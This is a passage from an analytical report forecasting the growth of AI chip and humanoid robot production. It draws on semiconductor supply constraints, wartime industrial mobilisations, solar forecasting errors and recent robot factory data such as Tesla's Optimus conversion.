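| 60% | 1.7 times |
| 86% | 1.2 times |

Most of that room is gone at 3nm. Epoch found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12 percent of 3nm to 5nm wafers in 2025. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60 percent of 3nm wafers in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. The figures differ partly because Epoch counts only accelerators, while Chiam and colleagues include the processors and networking chips that work alongside them. But the main accelerator families have also all been moving to 3nm at about the same time. The 60 percent figure is more relevant for forecasting new accelerators, since designers can't easily move a finished 3nm design to spare capacity on an older process.

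Raising AI's share of TSMC's 3nm capacity from 60 to 86 percent would let AI chip output at 3nm grow by a factor of 1.4 in 2027, on top of any capacity TSMC adds. After that, growth has to come from new fabs or another node. Phone makers are among the main early customers for 2nm, so AI chip designers may be able to take over some of their capacity there too.

Phones will use about 437,000 3nm wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that using a quarter of these for AI chips instead would produce about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips. TSMC has an incentive to make this switch, because AI customers pay more per chip and their demand is growing, while the phone market is saturated. Rising memory prices are also making phones more expensive, which should reduce phone sales and free some wafers.

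Those extra processors would still need memory, and shifting production from consumer devices to AI works less well for memory. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. If sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices fell by a quarter, that would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80 percent of the HBM that AI needs in 2026, but the same wafers could supply only about 27 percent of that need as HBM. Chiam and colleagues expect sales to fall by 10 to 15 percent, which would free enough wafers for 11 to 16 percent, and they think memory makers have already planned for a decline of that size. HBM also needs extra equipment for drilling and stacking the chips. And ordinary memory has become so expensive that it is now about as profitable as HBM, so its makers have less reason to switch.

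Little packaging or HBM capacity is left to divert from other products to AI chips, so increasing the supply of either means building new capacity. Epoch's estimates of the four designers' share of CoWoS packaging range from 80 percent to over 90 percent, and the four use over 90 percent of HBM.

### How fast output has grown

Counting chips is misleading when one new chip can do as many calculations as several older ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts sales into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion compares the peak number of 8-bit calculations each chip can do per second, so a TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

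Epoch AI estimates that, on this measure, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI's older estimate of 3.3-fold a year (range 2.7 to 4.1) covers the period since 2022, so it includes the faster growth of 2023. The more recent rate is the better starting point for a forecast. Epoch AI also estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in total by the end of 2025.

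Adding up Epoch's estimates for every chip it tracks makes it possible to separate more chips from better chips.

| | First quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | Increase | Increase per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 1.75 million | 2.70 million | 1.55 times | 1.3 times |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 0.92 million | 3.89 million | 4.2 times | 2.6 times |
| Computing power per chip | 0.53 | 1.44 | 2.7 times | 1.95 times |

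Computing power rose 4.2-fold, but the number of chips rose by only 55 percent. A forecaster who applied the 2.5-fold rate to the number of chips would predict far too many. Most of the individual estimates have ranges that span a factor of about two, and Epoch is least sure of Amazon's chips. Without Amazon, the number of chips still rose by 55 percent, and computing power rose 4.4-fold.

AI chips have improved partly by getting bigger. Nvidia's B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, but it contains two large pieces of processor silicon where the H100 has one, so it is only about 1.25 times as fast for the same area of silicon. The B300 also carries about twice as much HBM as the H200. The supply of wafers and memory therefore had to grow considerably faster than the number of chips. Average performance per chip also rose because Google and Amazon stopped selling or installing some small, weak models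 that had made up much of the 2024 total.

Other measurements divide the growth in computing power differently between the number of chips and the power of each chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year in the leading machines, so total computing power grew by a factor of about 2.6. That covers only the largest installations, whose owners can add chips by buying a bigger share of world output. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows that Google's TPU shipments rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the total computing power shipped doubled. Most of that increase came from the larger number of chips, but the comparison covers only one product over one quarter.

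The growth rate also depends on what is measured. Epoch estimates that computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. That capacity depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on calculations per second.

### What counts as a domestic chip

Epoch estimates that about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Very little of it was made there from start to finish. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes processor wafers for Nvidia and others, but TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nd Arizona Fab Reportedly to Install 3nm Gear in 3Q26* (2025) reports that the chips then go to Taiwan for packaging. The HBM comes mainly from Korea. If shipping to and from Taiwan stopped, the Arizona fab could keep making wafers, but nobody could turn them into Nvidia accelerators in the usual way.

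Several companies plan to fill the gaps. The table gives the first large American source for each step.

| Step | Company and place | Start of production |
|---|---|---|
| 4nm processor wafers | TSMC, Arizona | Late 2024 |
| 3nm processor wafers | TSMC, Arizona | Second half of 2027 |
| Leading-edge memory wafers | Micron, Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 (given December 2025) |
| Packaging of processor and memory | Amkor, Arizona | Early 2028 (given October 2025) |
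| Stacking memory chips into HBM | SK hynix, Indiana | Second half of 2028 (given April 2024) |

TSMC plans two packaging plants in Arizona, but they may not close the gap soon. TrendForce reported in mid-2025 that the first would break ground by the third quarter of 2026 and use SoIC, which bonds chips directly on top of each other, so CoWoS work would stay in Taiwan. Amkor's plant matters more for the first domestic accelerator because TSMC agreed in 2024 to have CoWoS packaging done there.

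When the United States can make a "domestic" AI chip depends on how many of these steps must happen there. If only the processor wafer counts, it has made AI chips since late 2024. Including packaging moves the date to early 2028. Requiring HBM stacked in the United States moves it to the second half of 2028, although SK hynix will make the memory chips inside those stacks in Korea. Micron could meet a stricter definition that also requires American memory chips by making them in Idaho, but when it announced its plan to stack HBM in the United States in 2025, it gave no firm date. No country is close to meeting a definition that includes the lithography machines, since ASML assembles them in the Netherlands from parts made in several other countries.

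The last step to arrive sets the date:

complete chip = the latest of the start dates for wafers, packaging and memory

The arrival date of a chip with American-stacked HBM depends on when SK hynix's plant opens, so a one-year delay there would delay the chip by a year, while opening Amkor's plant six months early would not bring it forward.

The forecast date for the whole chain also has to be later than the dates for its parts. Suppose packaging and HBM stacking each have a 50 percent chance of being ready by the end of 2028. If their delays are independent, the chance that both are ready is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. For even odds that both are ready, each would need a chance of about 71 percent, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The delays are probably not independent, because weak demand or a shortage of installers would hold up both plants, so the chance that both are ready is probably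 between 25 percent and the 50 percent for either plant alone.

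## How fast industries have grown when demand suddenly rose

Demand for AI chips has risen steeply since late 2022, and robot makers would face a similar surge if a humanoid robot could do most physical work. The closest precedents are earlier sudden surges in demand, and most of the well-recorded ones happened in wartime. Denain and Rivière collected six and gave each an annual production multiplier before and after the surge. The last column below divides the multiplier after the surge by the one before it.

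| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

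### Where the range of 1.4 to 2.2 comes from

Denain and Rivière put the speed-up at 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range covers the fighters, both sets of tanks and the shells, but not synthetic rubber, which sped up the most, or drones, which sped up the least.

Dropping the lowest and highest cases leaves the median speed-up at about 1.7 but makes the range of forecasts much narrower, because the speed-up compounds every year. In Denain and Rivière's robot scenario, humanoid output is 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and doubles every nine months, which multiplies it by 2.52 each year. Raising that annual multiplier by the remaining speed-ups, 1.4 to 2.2 times, gives 9 to 34 million a year by the end of 2030, which they round to 10 to 30 million. With the two dropped cases, the range would run from 5 million, using the drone speed-up, to about 320 million, using the rubber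 speed-up, which is several times the number of cars the world makes in a year.

There are good reasons to exclude both. Rubber started from almost nothing, so its multiplier mainly reflects how little the country made at first.

The drone figure in the table is probably mislabeled. It is listed as growth in FPV drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. Denain and Rivière say that production of these drones began in small workshops and passed 2 million a year, which is hardly possible at 32 percent annual growth. The multiplier of 1.32 is much closer to that of the worldwide market for all drones, which is about 16 million a year and doubles every 33 months (a multiplier of 1.29). If the figure does cover all drones, it measures the war's effect on a far larger market, and war drones alone grew much faster.

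Another problem with using a ratio is that the faster a product is already growing, the faster the method predicts it will grow after a shock. A speed-up of 2.2 would take humanoids from 2.52 to 5.5 times a year, faster than any industry in the table. American tanks, the only case already growing quickly before the shock, reached 4.47 times a year. At that rate, humanoid output would be about 18 million a year by the end of 2030. This seems a better upper limit than 34 million, and it is closer to what Denain and Rivière found by looking at factories and parts.

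### Ford's bomber plant

The multipliers describe whole industries, so they don't show how long each factory took. The most famous example is Ford's plant at Willow Run, Michigan, which made the four-engined B-24 bomber.

In March 1941, nine months before the United States entered the war, Ford won a $480 million contract for 800 complete bombers and 1,200 kits of parts for other companies to assemble, according to Business Insider. Ford broke ground on farmland in April, according to *Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant* from Mac's Motor City Garage. Ford's engineers had divided the plane into 11 major assemblies and 69 smaller ones so that workers could build it in sequence, like a car.

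Ford's first bomber came off the line 14 months after groundbreaking, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*. Mac's Motor City Garage says the first one flew out in September 1942, in month 17. After that, output rose slowly. History of War's *Liberator Production Pool* reports that in September 1943 the air force's Materiel Command suggested that the government take over the plant. By the end of that year, 32 months after groundbreaking, Ford had finished only 1,315 complete aircraft.

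Ford had promised to build one bomber an hour at its Willow Run plant. It reached that rate in April 1944, 36 months after groundbreaking, when workers built 453 aircraft in 468 working hours, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. The plant ran two nine-hour shifts six days a week, so it averaged about 15 bombers per calendar day that month. It built roughly four-fifths of its 6,792 complete bombers after 1943.

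Design changes caused much of the delay. Ford shaped parts with hard steel dies, which were precise and long-lasting but made later changes to the bomber difficult. The Army issued eight changes to the B-24 between September 1940 and December 1941, and more followed after the plant opened. The Detroit Historical Society says Ford also struggled to attract workers from Detroit because the plant was far away and had little housing nearby.

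Willow Run took a little longer than most. The official air force history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, gives average times for the new and converted plants that supplied the service:

| Project | Average months to full operation |
|---|---|
| Building a new assembly plant | 31 (18 to the first acceptable plane) |
| Switching a working plant to another type of plane | 28 |
| Building a new engine plant | 23 |
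| Converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines | about 23 |
| Expanding a working plant | 21 |

Converting a car-engine factory saved almost no time over building a new engine plant, because making the special machinery took about as long as building a new plant. Expanding a working aircraft plant was faster than building a new one but still took almost two years.

None of the combat-plane plants authorised after June 1940 had produced a plane by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, so older plants had to supply the early growth in aircraft production. From 1940 to 1944, twelve enlarged prewar plants made more than half of all airframes by weight.

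Total airframe output by weight grew more than 40-fold between 1940 and 1944, multiplying by about 2.5 each year, close to the 2.8 for fighters. But the industry had a head start because Britain and France began ordering American planes in 1938. The official history estimates that the expansion they paid for brought peak production forward by as much as a year. Measuring the mobilisation from Pearl Harbor therefore makes it look faster than it was.

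### Synthetic rubber

American rubber makers began with less. In 1939 almost nobody in military or political circles had considered making a synthetic substitute in the United States, according to Solo (1958), in *Synthetic Rubber*. Japan then cut off 90 percent of the country's natural rubber soon after Pearl Harbor. The Polymer Science Learning Center gives the output of GR-S, the government's name for its general-purpose synthetic rubber:

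| Year | GR-S output (tons) | Multiple of the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | – |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 49 |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 3.7 |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 1.1 |

The average annual multiplier depends almost entirely on the starting year. It is 5.9 from 1942 to 1945 but only 2.0 from 1943 to 1945. Denain and Rivière's figure of 4.65 lies between the two and also depends on the starting year. The time the work took is more useful. They note that the country needed four years to build the industry from near zero, even with lavish public money.

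Individual plants went up quickly. At Institute, West Virginia, builders began the first unit for making butadiene, the main ingredient of GR-S rubber, in April 1942 and had it running in January 1943, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. The site was a flat former airfield, and the chemistry was not new, since Germany already made an equivalent rubber.

The government also removed the usual reasons for companies to work separately. It took control of about 51 plants around 1943, and the firms shared their patents, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008). According to NIST, the federal standards agency, the plants had to meet uniform specifications, and the country spent as much on rubber as on the atomic bomb.

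Even this programme probably fell short of expectations. Time's wartime article *Post-Baruch Report* forecast more than a million tons of synthetic rubber of all types in 1944. Output that year of GR-S, by far the largest type, was about two-thirds of that, and other types made up some of the difference.

### Artillery shells

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Army set out to make many more 155mm shells, the standard ammunition for its heavy howitzers. A shell is far simpler than a bomber, and the Army had made this type of shell for decades, so production should have been easy to scale up. The table compares the monthly rates the Army promised with those it achieved.

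| Promise made | Promised monthly rate | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 70,000–80,000 by the end of the year | about 40,000 |
| Before mid-2025 | 100,000 by October 2025 | 36,000 in March 2026 |
| July 2025 | 100,000 by about spring 2026 | 36,000 in March 2026 |

The first promise comes from Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*. In June 2025 the Army still expected to reach 100,000 shells a month only a few months late, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). But a month later, *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025) reported that output had been stuck at 40,000 for nearly a year. The 36,000 figure comes from the Pentagon's inspector general, reported in Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026).

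US production of 155 mm artillery shells rose from about 14,500 a month when Russia invaded Ukraine to 40,000 roughly 30 months later, growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Over the four years to March 2026, the inspector general's figures give a factor of only about 1.26 a year. Denain and Rivière's figure of 1.7 covers the United States and the EU together. A forecaster who used the longer US record would put the speed-up below the bottom of their range.

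The inspector general blamed the shortfall on the metal bodies of the shells. The next table, from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026), shows monthly output at the four plants that supply them.

| Plant | Planned | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
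| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The plants made about 46,000 shell bodies a month, but the Army finished only 36,000 shells. So metal parts may not have been the only problem, unless the figures cover different periods.

Mesquite was the only new plant of the four, and it failed. The Army gave General Dynamics the work in November 2022, and the plant opened in May 2024. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) explains that the company adapted machinery designed for an older shell to save time. The adapted machines never made a usable body for the newer shell, which is slightly longer and heavier. In ProPublica's *Fiasco in the Factory*, former workers said that robot arms caught fire and that presses misshaped nearly every shell. By August 2025, General Dynamics had missed eight deadlines. ProPublica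 puts the cost to taxpayers at $533 million. General Dynamics disputes the account but has not publicly specified any errors.

Upgrading an old plant was no guarantee either. Scranton missed its target by 20,000 bodies a month because of problems with new equipment.

The Army now expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. Actual output could be lower, because filling and packing is only the last stage of production and depends on the supply of shell bodies. Without the Mesquite plant, the other three would supply only 71,000 bodies a month, even if they all met their targets.

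In March 2023 the EU promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but it too was late. It had delivered 330,000 by the end of January 2024, mostly from existing stocks (Euronews 2024), and reached a million that November, eight months after the deadline (Bortoletto 2024). Because many of the shells came from stocks, the deliveries overstate how much European production rose. Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, later admitted that officials had not known the industry's real capacity when they made the promise, according to Militarnyi's *EU Delivers 980,000 Out Of Promised 1 million Shells to Ukraine*.

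France made 30,000 shells in 2022 and now makes 60,000 a year, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). The country wants to make 150,000 in 2029. In October 2026, more than four years into the surge in demand, the only French company that can make the shell bodies went into receivership. Rising demand for a finished product evidently doesn't ensure that every supplier has enough money to expand, or even to survive.

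### Solar panels

Some industries have grown much faster in peacetime than official forecasters expected. Solar power is the best-known example. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016.

Even the agency's short-range forecasts were too low. In November 2020 it expected the world to add about 107 GW that year, but the total was about 134 GW. In mid-2023 it expected about 286 GW for the year, but the world added more than 400 GW.

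The IEA's 2009 projection implied that installed capacity would grow about 12 percent a year, but it actually grew around 44 percent a year to the end of 2016. The IEA describes its long-range figures as scenarios that assume particular policies, which excuses some of the error. But because the projection held policy fixed, it missed the subsidies that governments kept adding, the factories that Chinese manufacturers kept building, and the buyers that lower prices attracted.

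An industry's total output can beat forecasts, as solar's did, even when individual plants open a year later than promised, because many other companies are building plants at the same time. Common delays to individual projects are therefore not enough reason to push back a forecast for the whole industry.

Peacetime growth was slower than wartime growth but lasted longer. Solar capacity grew about 13-fold in the seven years to 2016. Wartime fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year, a rate that would give the same growth in two and a half years, but it kept up that pace for only a few years.

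Solar is also a hand-picked example, and official forecasts for other technologies have been too high. In the 1970s, forecasters expected world nuclear capacity in 2000 to be several times the actual figure of roughly 350 GW. Solar panels are small, identical and made in factories, while each nuclear plant is a large construction project. Robots are more like solar panels. Chips are also small and identical, but the fabs that make them are large construction projects.

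### What the fast cases had in common

Four conditions helped the fast industries, though none had all of them in full.

Existing plants can help an industry grow quickly. Most aircraft built early in the wartime buildup came from enlarged factories, and the existing artillery shell plant at Wilkes-Barre met its target while the new one at Mesquite made nothing. However, no other kind of factory can become a leading-edge fab. Chipmakers can shift wafers from phone makers to AI customers, but at 3nm they have already made most of that shift. Advanced packaging is easier to put in old buildings, as TSMC's purchase of a display-panel factory shows. Robot makers are better placed than chipmakers because they could convert car plants.

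A fixed design helped some industries scale up quickly. Rubber plants made one main product to a common specification, while Willow Run lost time to design changes and Mesquite failed because its machines were meant for a different shell. But the official air force history argues that freezing the 1940 plane models for mass production might have been disastrous, because they soon became outdated. AI chip designers often release new models, but a fab can usually make them on the same machines if the process stays the same. Humanoid makers haven't settled on a design, so a line built for one model may need expensive changes for the next.

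In the summer of 1940, American aircraft makers refused to sign contracts because they feared the emergency would end and leave them with useless factories. Seven weeks after Congress provided money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. The companies agreed to sign only after Congress let them write off new plants against tax over five years and replaced the cap on their profits with a tax. The government eventually paid 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants. By comparison, the grant and tax credit offered for TSMC's $65 billion Arizona plan in 2024 came to at most about 35 percent of the cost.

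The companies' fears were reasonable. In September 1944, the government drastically cut its bomber order from Ford, which was planning to raise output at Willow Run to 650 a month. AI chipmakers have large customers willing to sign long contracts, which reduces the risk of losing orders. Humanoid makers mostly sell to buyers who want robots for research or marketing, according to Denain and Rivière, and nobody has promised to buy millions of robots.

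During World War II, the US government stopped production of passenger cars and light trucks after 31 January 1942. Carmakers had used 18 percent of the country's steel and half its rubber in 1939, so the order freed a lot of material, as well as factories and workers. No government has ordered chipmakers to stop making phone chips. High prices redirect some supply to AI, but they work more slowly than an order, and they don't help a supplier that can't afford to expand.

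State involvement doesn't guarantee coordination. In November 2026, more than four years after the war in Ukraine began, the US Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to its requirements (Peck 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

AI chips therefore have strong demand and private money, but few existing plants could be converted to make them, and no government is controlling materials on their behalf. Existing plants could be converted to make robots, but the other three conditions are so far missing.

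Demand for AI chips has already jumped, and their recent growth rates reflect it. Multiplying those rates by the speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 would count the same demand shock twice, unless the forecaster expects another one, such as a government taking over the industry. Humanoid robots have not yet had such a shock, so a forecaster has to estimate how likely one is before applying the speed-up.

### The mobilisations people forget

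People mostly write about successful mobilisations, so any list of famous cases will make fast growth look easier than it is. The Willow Run bomber plant has museum exhibits, but few people have heard of the Higgins aircraft plant in New Orleans, which cost more than $23 million and produced two cargo planes before the war ended.

Omitting failed plants affects plant averages more than industry totals. The 31-month average for reaching full operation almost certainly excludes Higgins, which never reached it. But national aircraft output includes the two planes Higgins built, so the fighter and tank multipliers already account for failed plants within a successful industry.

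The multipliers don't account for whole industries that failed. Every Second World War case in the table comes from the United States or the Soviet Union, both of which won. German and Japanese manufacturers needed output just as urgently but faced bombing and shortages of fuel and metal. A shortage of one essential material could also limit production of AI chips or robots, however high demand is.

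A fairer set of cases would include every industry whose orders suddenly rose, chosen before looking at how much it produced. The American shell programme comes closest, because the Army published its target in advance. Five months after the deadline, output was 36 percent of the promised rate, and one of the four plants making shell bodies had met its goal. One programme is too few to estimate a failure rate, but it is a reason to put substantial probability below 1.4.

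## How fast robot factories and their parts can expand

Robot output could grow faster than chip output, partly because robot makers can convert old car plants. How much faster depends on how many robots companies make now and how quickly they and their suppliers can add capacity.

### How many robots companies make now

Denain and Rivière estimate world output in 2025 for five kinds of robot. They base the doubling times on the trend between 2022 and 2025.

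| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 42 months |

The past growth in humanoid robot production is weak evidence about future growth, partly because it started from a low base. If output doubled every six months to reach 16,000 in 2025, it was only about 250 in 2022 (16,000 ÷ 2^6), small enough for a few large orders to double it.

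The buyers are also unusual. IDC (2026), a market research firm, found that more than 85 percent of humanoid deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. This demand could run out before humanoids do much physical work. But a humanoid that could do such work would attract far more buyers than the trend reflects, so the trend could be too high or too low. Denain and Rivière extrapolate that if the trend continued, output would reach about 75 million robots in 2031, roughly the number of passenger cars the world now makes each year.

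Denain and Rivière trust the trend for four-legged robots more, because customers buy them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers have also brought prices more than 90 percent below those of the American company Boston Dynamics. The cheapest models now cost about $1,600.

Robotic arms are a mature industry, which the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) tracks. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). IFR expected 575,000 installations in 2025 when it published that report, but factories installed over 600,000, according to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. IFR now forecasts 655,000 for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029. At that rate, annual installations would double in about ten years, compared with Denain and Rivière's eight years.

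China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, and the United States installed almost 38,500. These figures don't measure how many robots each country made, but Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 percent of the robots installed in China.

### Humanoid output in 2026

Humanoid robot output has kept growing quickly, though estimates of it differ. For the first half of 2026, TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites the research firm Smart Analytics Global's count of 19,100, while Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000.

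Chinese industry groups claim more than that for Chinese companies alone. One group put shipments at over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and the head of another put them at over 40,000 (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

Differences in what people count may explain some of the disagreement, but not most of it. The Chinese maker Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, and those figures differ by only about 10 percent. The group that claimed 40,000 didn't disclose its method.

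Counterpoint's count is the most useful for measuring growth because the firm has published it for several periods. It counted 16,000 humanoids for 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026), a figure that matches Denain and Rivière's baseline. For 2026, it counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, as IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports.

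Counterpoint's data roughly match figures from AgiBot, the largest maker. Counterpoint's data imply that AgiBot shipped about 5,000 robots in 2025, 9,700 in the first half of 2026 and 4,600 in the third quarter, or 19,300 in total. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* says AgiBot built its 20,000th robot in September. This check isn't fully independent, because Counterpoint may rely partly on information from AgiBot.

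Shipments rose from an average of about 11,000 a quarter in the first half to 16,000 in the third quarter. That is a 45 percent increase over the four and a half months between the midpoints of the two periods, or a doubling time of about eight months. At that rate, annual output would grow from 64,000 in August 2026 to about 250,000 at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière's scenario assumes 200,000 by then, so the industry is slightly ahead of it.

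Some analysts have been too cautious. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese companies to sell about 28,000 humanoids in 2026, but those companies had almost certainly shipped more than that by September. Unitree's target for the year was 10,000 to 20,000, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長*. Counterpoint's figures imply that Unitree had shipped about 11,000 by the end of September, already within its target range.

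Most of these robots still don't do factory work. Entertainment, research and data collection accounted for more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half, compared with 13 percent for manufacturing and 5 percent for warehouses and logistics. Growth in the third quarter came mainly from robots that greet, guide or serve the public. AgiBot, for example, expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Counterpoint describes the industrial deployments as still at the proof-of-concept stage, so the newer data only partly resolve the objection about unusual buyers.

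American companies make far fewer. Fortune cites an estimate that Tesla and Figure, a Californian start-up, each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025. Figure has since announced that it raised production from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, which it calls a 24-fold increase. But Barrientos, in *Figure Claims 12,000 Humanoid Robots Per Year*, gives its output as 55 a week. If the line originally ran every day, it made seven robots a week, so weekly output rose about eightfold. A 24-fold increase would require the faster line to run around the clock.

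### How long a robot factory takes

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai is the best-known example of a factory built quickly. It began trial production 8 months after groundbreaking, although the public didn't receive the first cars until a year after groundbreaking. Tesla already made the same car in California, so unlike most humanoid makers, it didn't have to develop the product and the factory at the same time.

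Denain and Rivière use Shanghai and other projects to estimate how long a robot factory would take if demand were huge and money plentiful.

| Route | Months |
|---|---|
| New factory in China, at best | 6–9 |
| New factory in China, usually | 10–12 |
| New factory in most Western countries | 24 or more |
| Retooling an American car plant | 6–10 |

The retooling figure draws on Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, where converting from petrol to electric cars is estimated to take 8 to 10 months. For an American company in a hurry, converting a plant could therefore save more than a year over building a new one. In China it saves little, because a new factory can be built just as fast.

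Converting a plant to robot production could take longer than Louisville's conversion. A plant that switches from one car to another keeps its trained car workers and some of its equipment, while a robot line needs different machines and tests. American car-engine factories took about 23 months to switch to aircraft engines in the Second World War. However, that figure measures the time to full operation, while Denain and Rivière's seems to measure only the time until the plant starts producing again.

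A factory can also open long before it runs at full capacity. The Chinese company UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 but ended the year with capacity for more than 6,000 a year. According to evidenceengineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*, Leju Robotics opened a line in Foshan, China, in late March 2026 that can assemble a humanoid every 30 minutes, or 10,000 a year. Leju shipped only 650 robots in the first half of the year, which the line could build in 325 hours at that speed. Evidenceengineering blames shortages of geared motors, gearboxes and magnets but offers little evidence, and Leju may simply have lacked orders.

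### Tesla's conversion in California

Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X at Fremont, California, and used the space for its Optimus robot. This is a direct test of how fast an American company can convert a car line to make humanoid robots.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Elon Musk announces the end of the two cars |
| Early May | The last cars leave the line, and Tesla clears it in 46 days |
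| April to June | Tesla builds a few dozen Optimus robots a week in small test batches |
| August | Tesla reportedly builds several hundred a week |
| 21 October | Tesla announces production on its high-volume lines |

The conversion took about five and a half months from the last cars to the announcement, slightly below Denain and Rivière's range. Counted from January, when Tesla could already have been ordering equipment, it took nine months, within the range. Both counts end at the start of production, and output has barely begun to ramp up.

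In an announcement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), Tesla called the robots "the first production-quality bots we've built" and said the manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product. It gave neither a price nor the number of robots it had made, according to Infobae, and listed the plant as in its early ramp.

The available numbers come from press reports. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week in August. Managers wanted an automated line capable of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. The report also describes fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers that couldn't maintain quality at higher volumes. Tesla used most of the robots for its own testing,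 training and data collection.

These accounts are compatible. Tesla claims that its process is good enough for a commercial product, while The Information reported that the robot was not yet the version Tesla plans to sell. That version has to meet stricter standards for durability and reliability. According to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, Musk expects engineers to work on the design, reliability and service life until the end of 2027, when Tesla plans to begin deliveries to other companies. He also expects output to rise slowly at first.

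If "several hundred" means 300 to 500, Tesla's August rate was equivalent to 16,000 to 26,000 robots a year, at least as many as the whole world made in 2025. But Tesla isn't among Counterpoint's five largest suppliers for the third quarter, even though the smallest of those shipped only about 800 robots, fewer than Tesla would have built in August alone. This is probably because Counterpoint counts shipments to customers and Tesla kept its robots. Forecasters of humanoid output should therefore decide at the start whether to count robots that companies build for their own use.

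### Floor space and workers for 10 million humanoids

To see what much larger production would require, Denain and Rivière estimate the factory space for 10 million humanoids a year. They start from Agility's RoboFab, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will achieve 60 percent of the target:

6,000 robots ÷ 70,000 square feet = about 0.09 robots per square foot per year

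Dividing 10 million by 0.09 gives about 110 million square feet, which they equate to roughly 20 factories like Tesla's in Texas. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on a target that RoboFab is far from meeting.

| Basis | Robots or cars per square foot per year | Floor space for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFab's full target | 0.14 | 70 million square feet |
| Car factories | 0.1 | 100 million square feet |
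| 60 percent of RoboFab's target | 0.09 | 110 million square feet |
| RoboFab's current output, at most | 0.007 | 1.4 billion square feet |

Car factories already achieve about the same density with a much larger product, which makes 0.09 believable. RoboFab's current output is low partly because it has few orders, so the last row is not a serious forecast.

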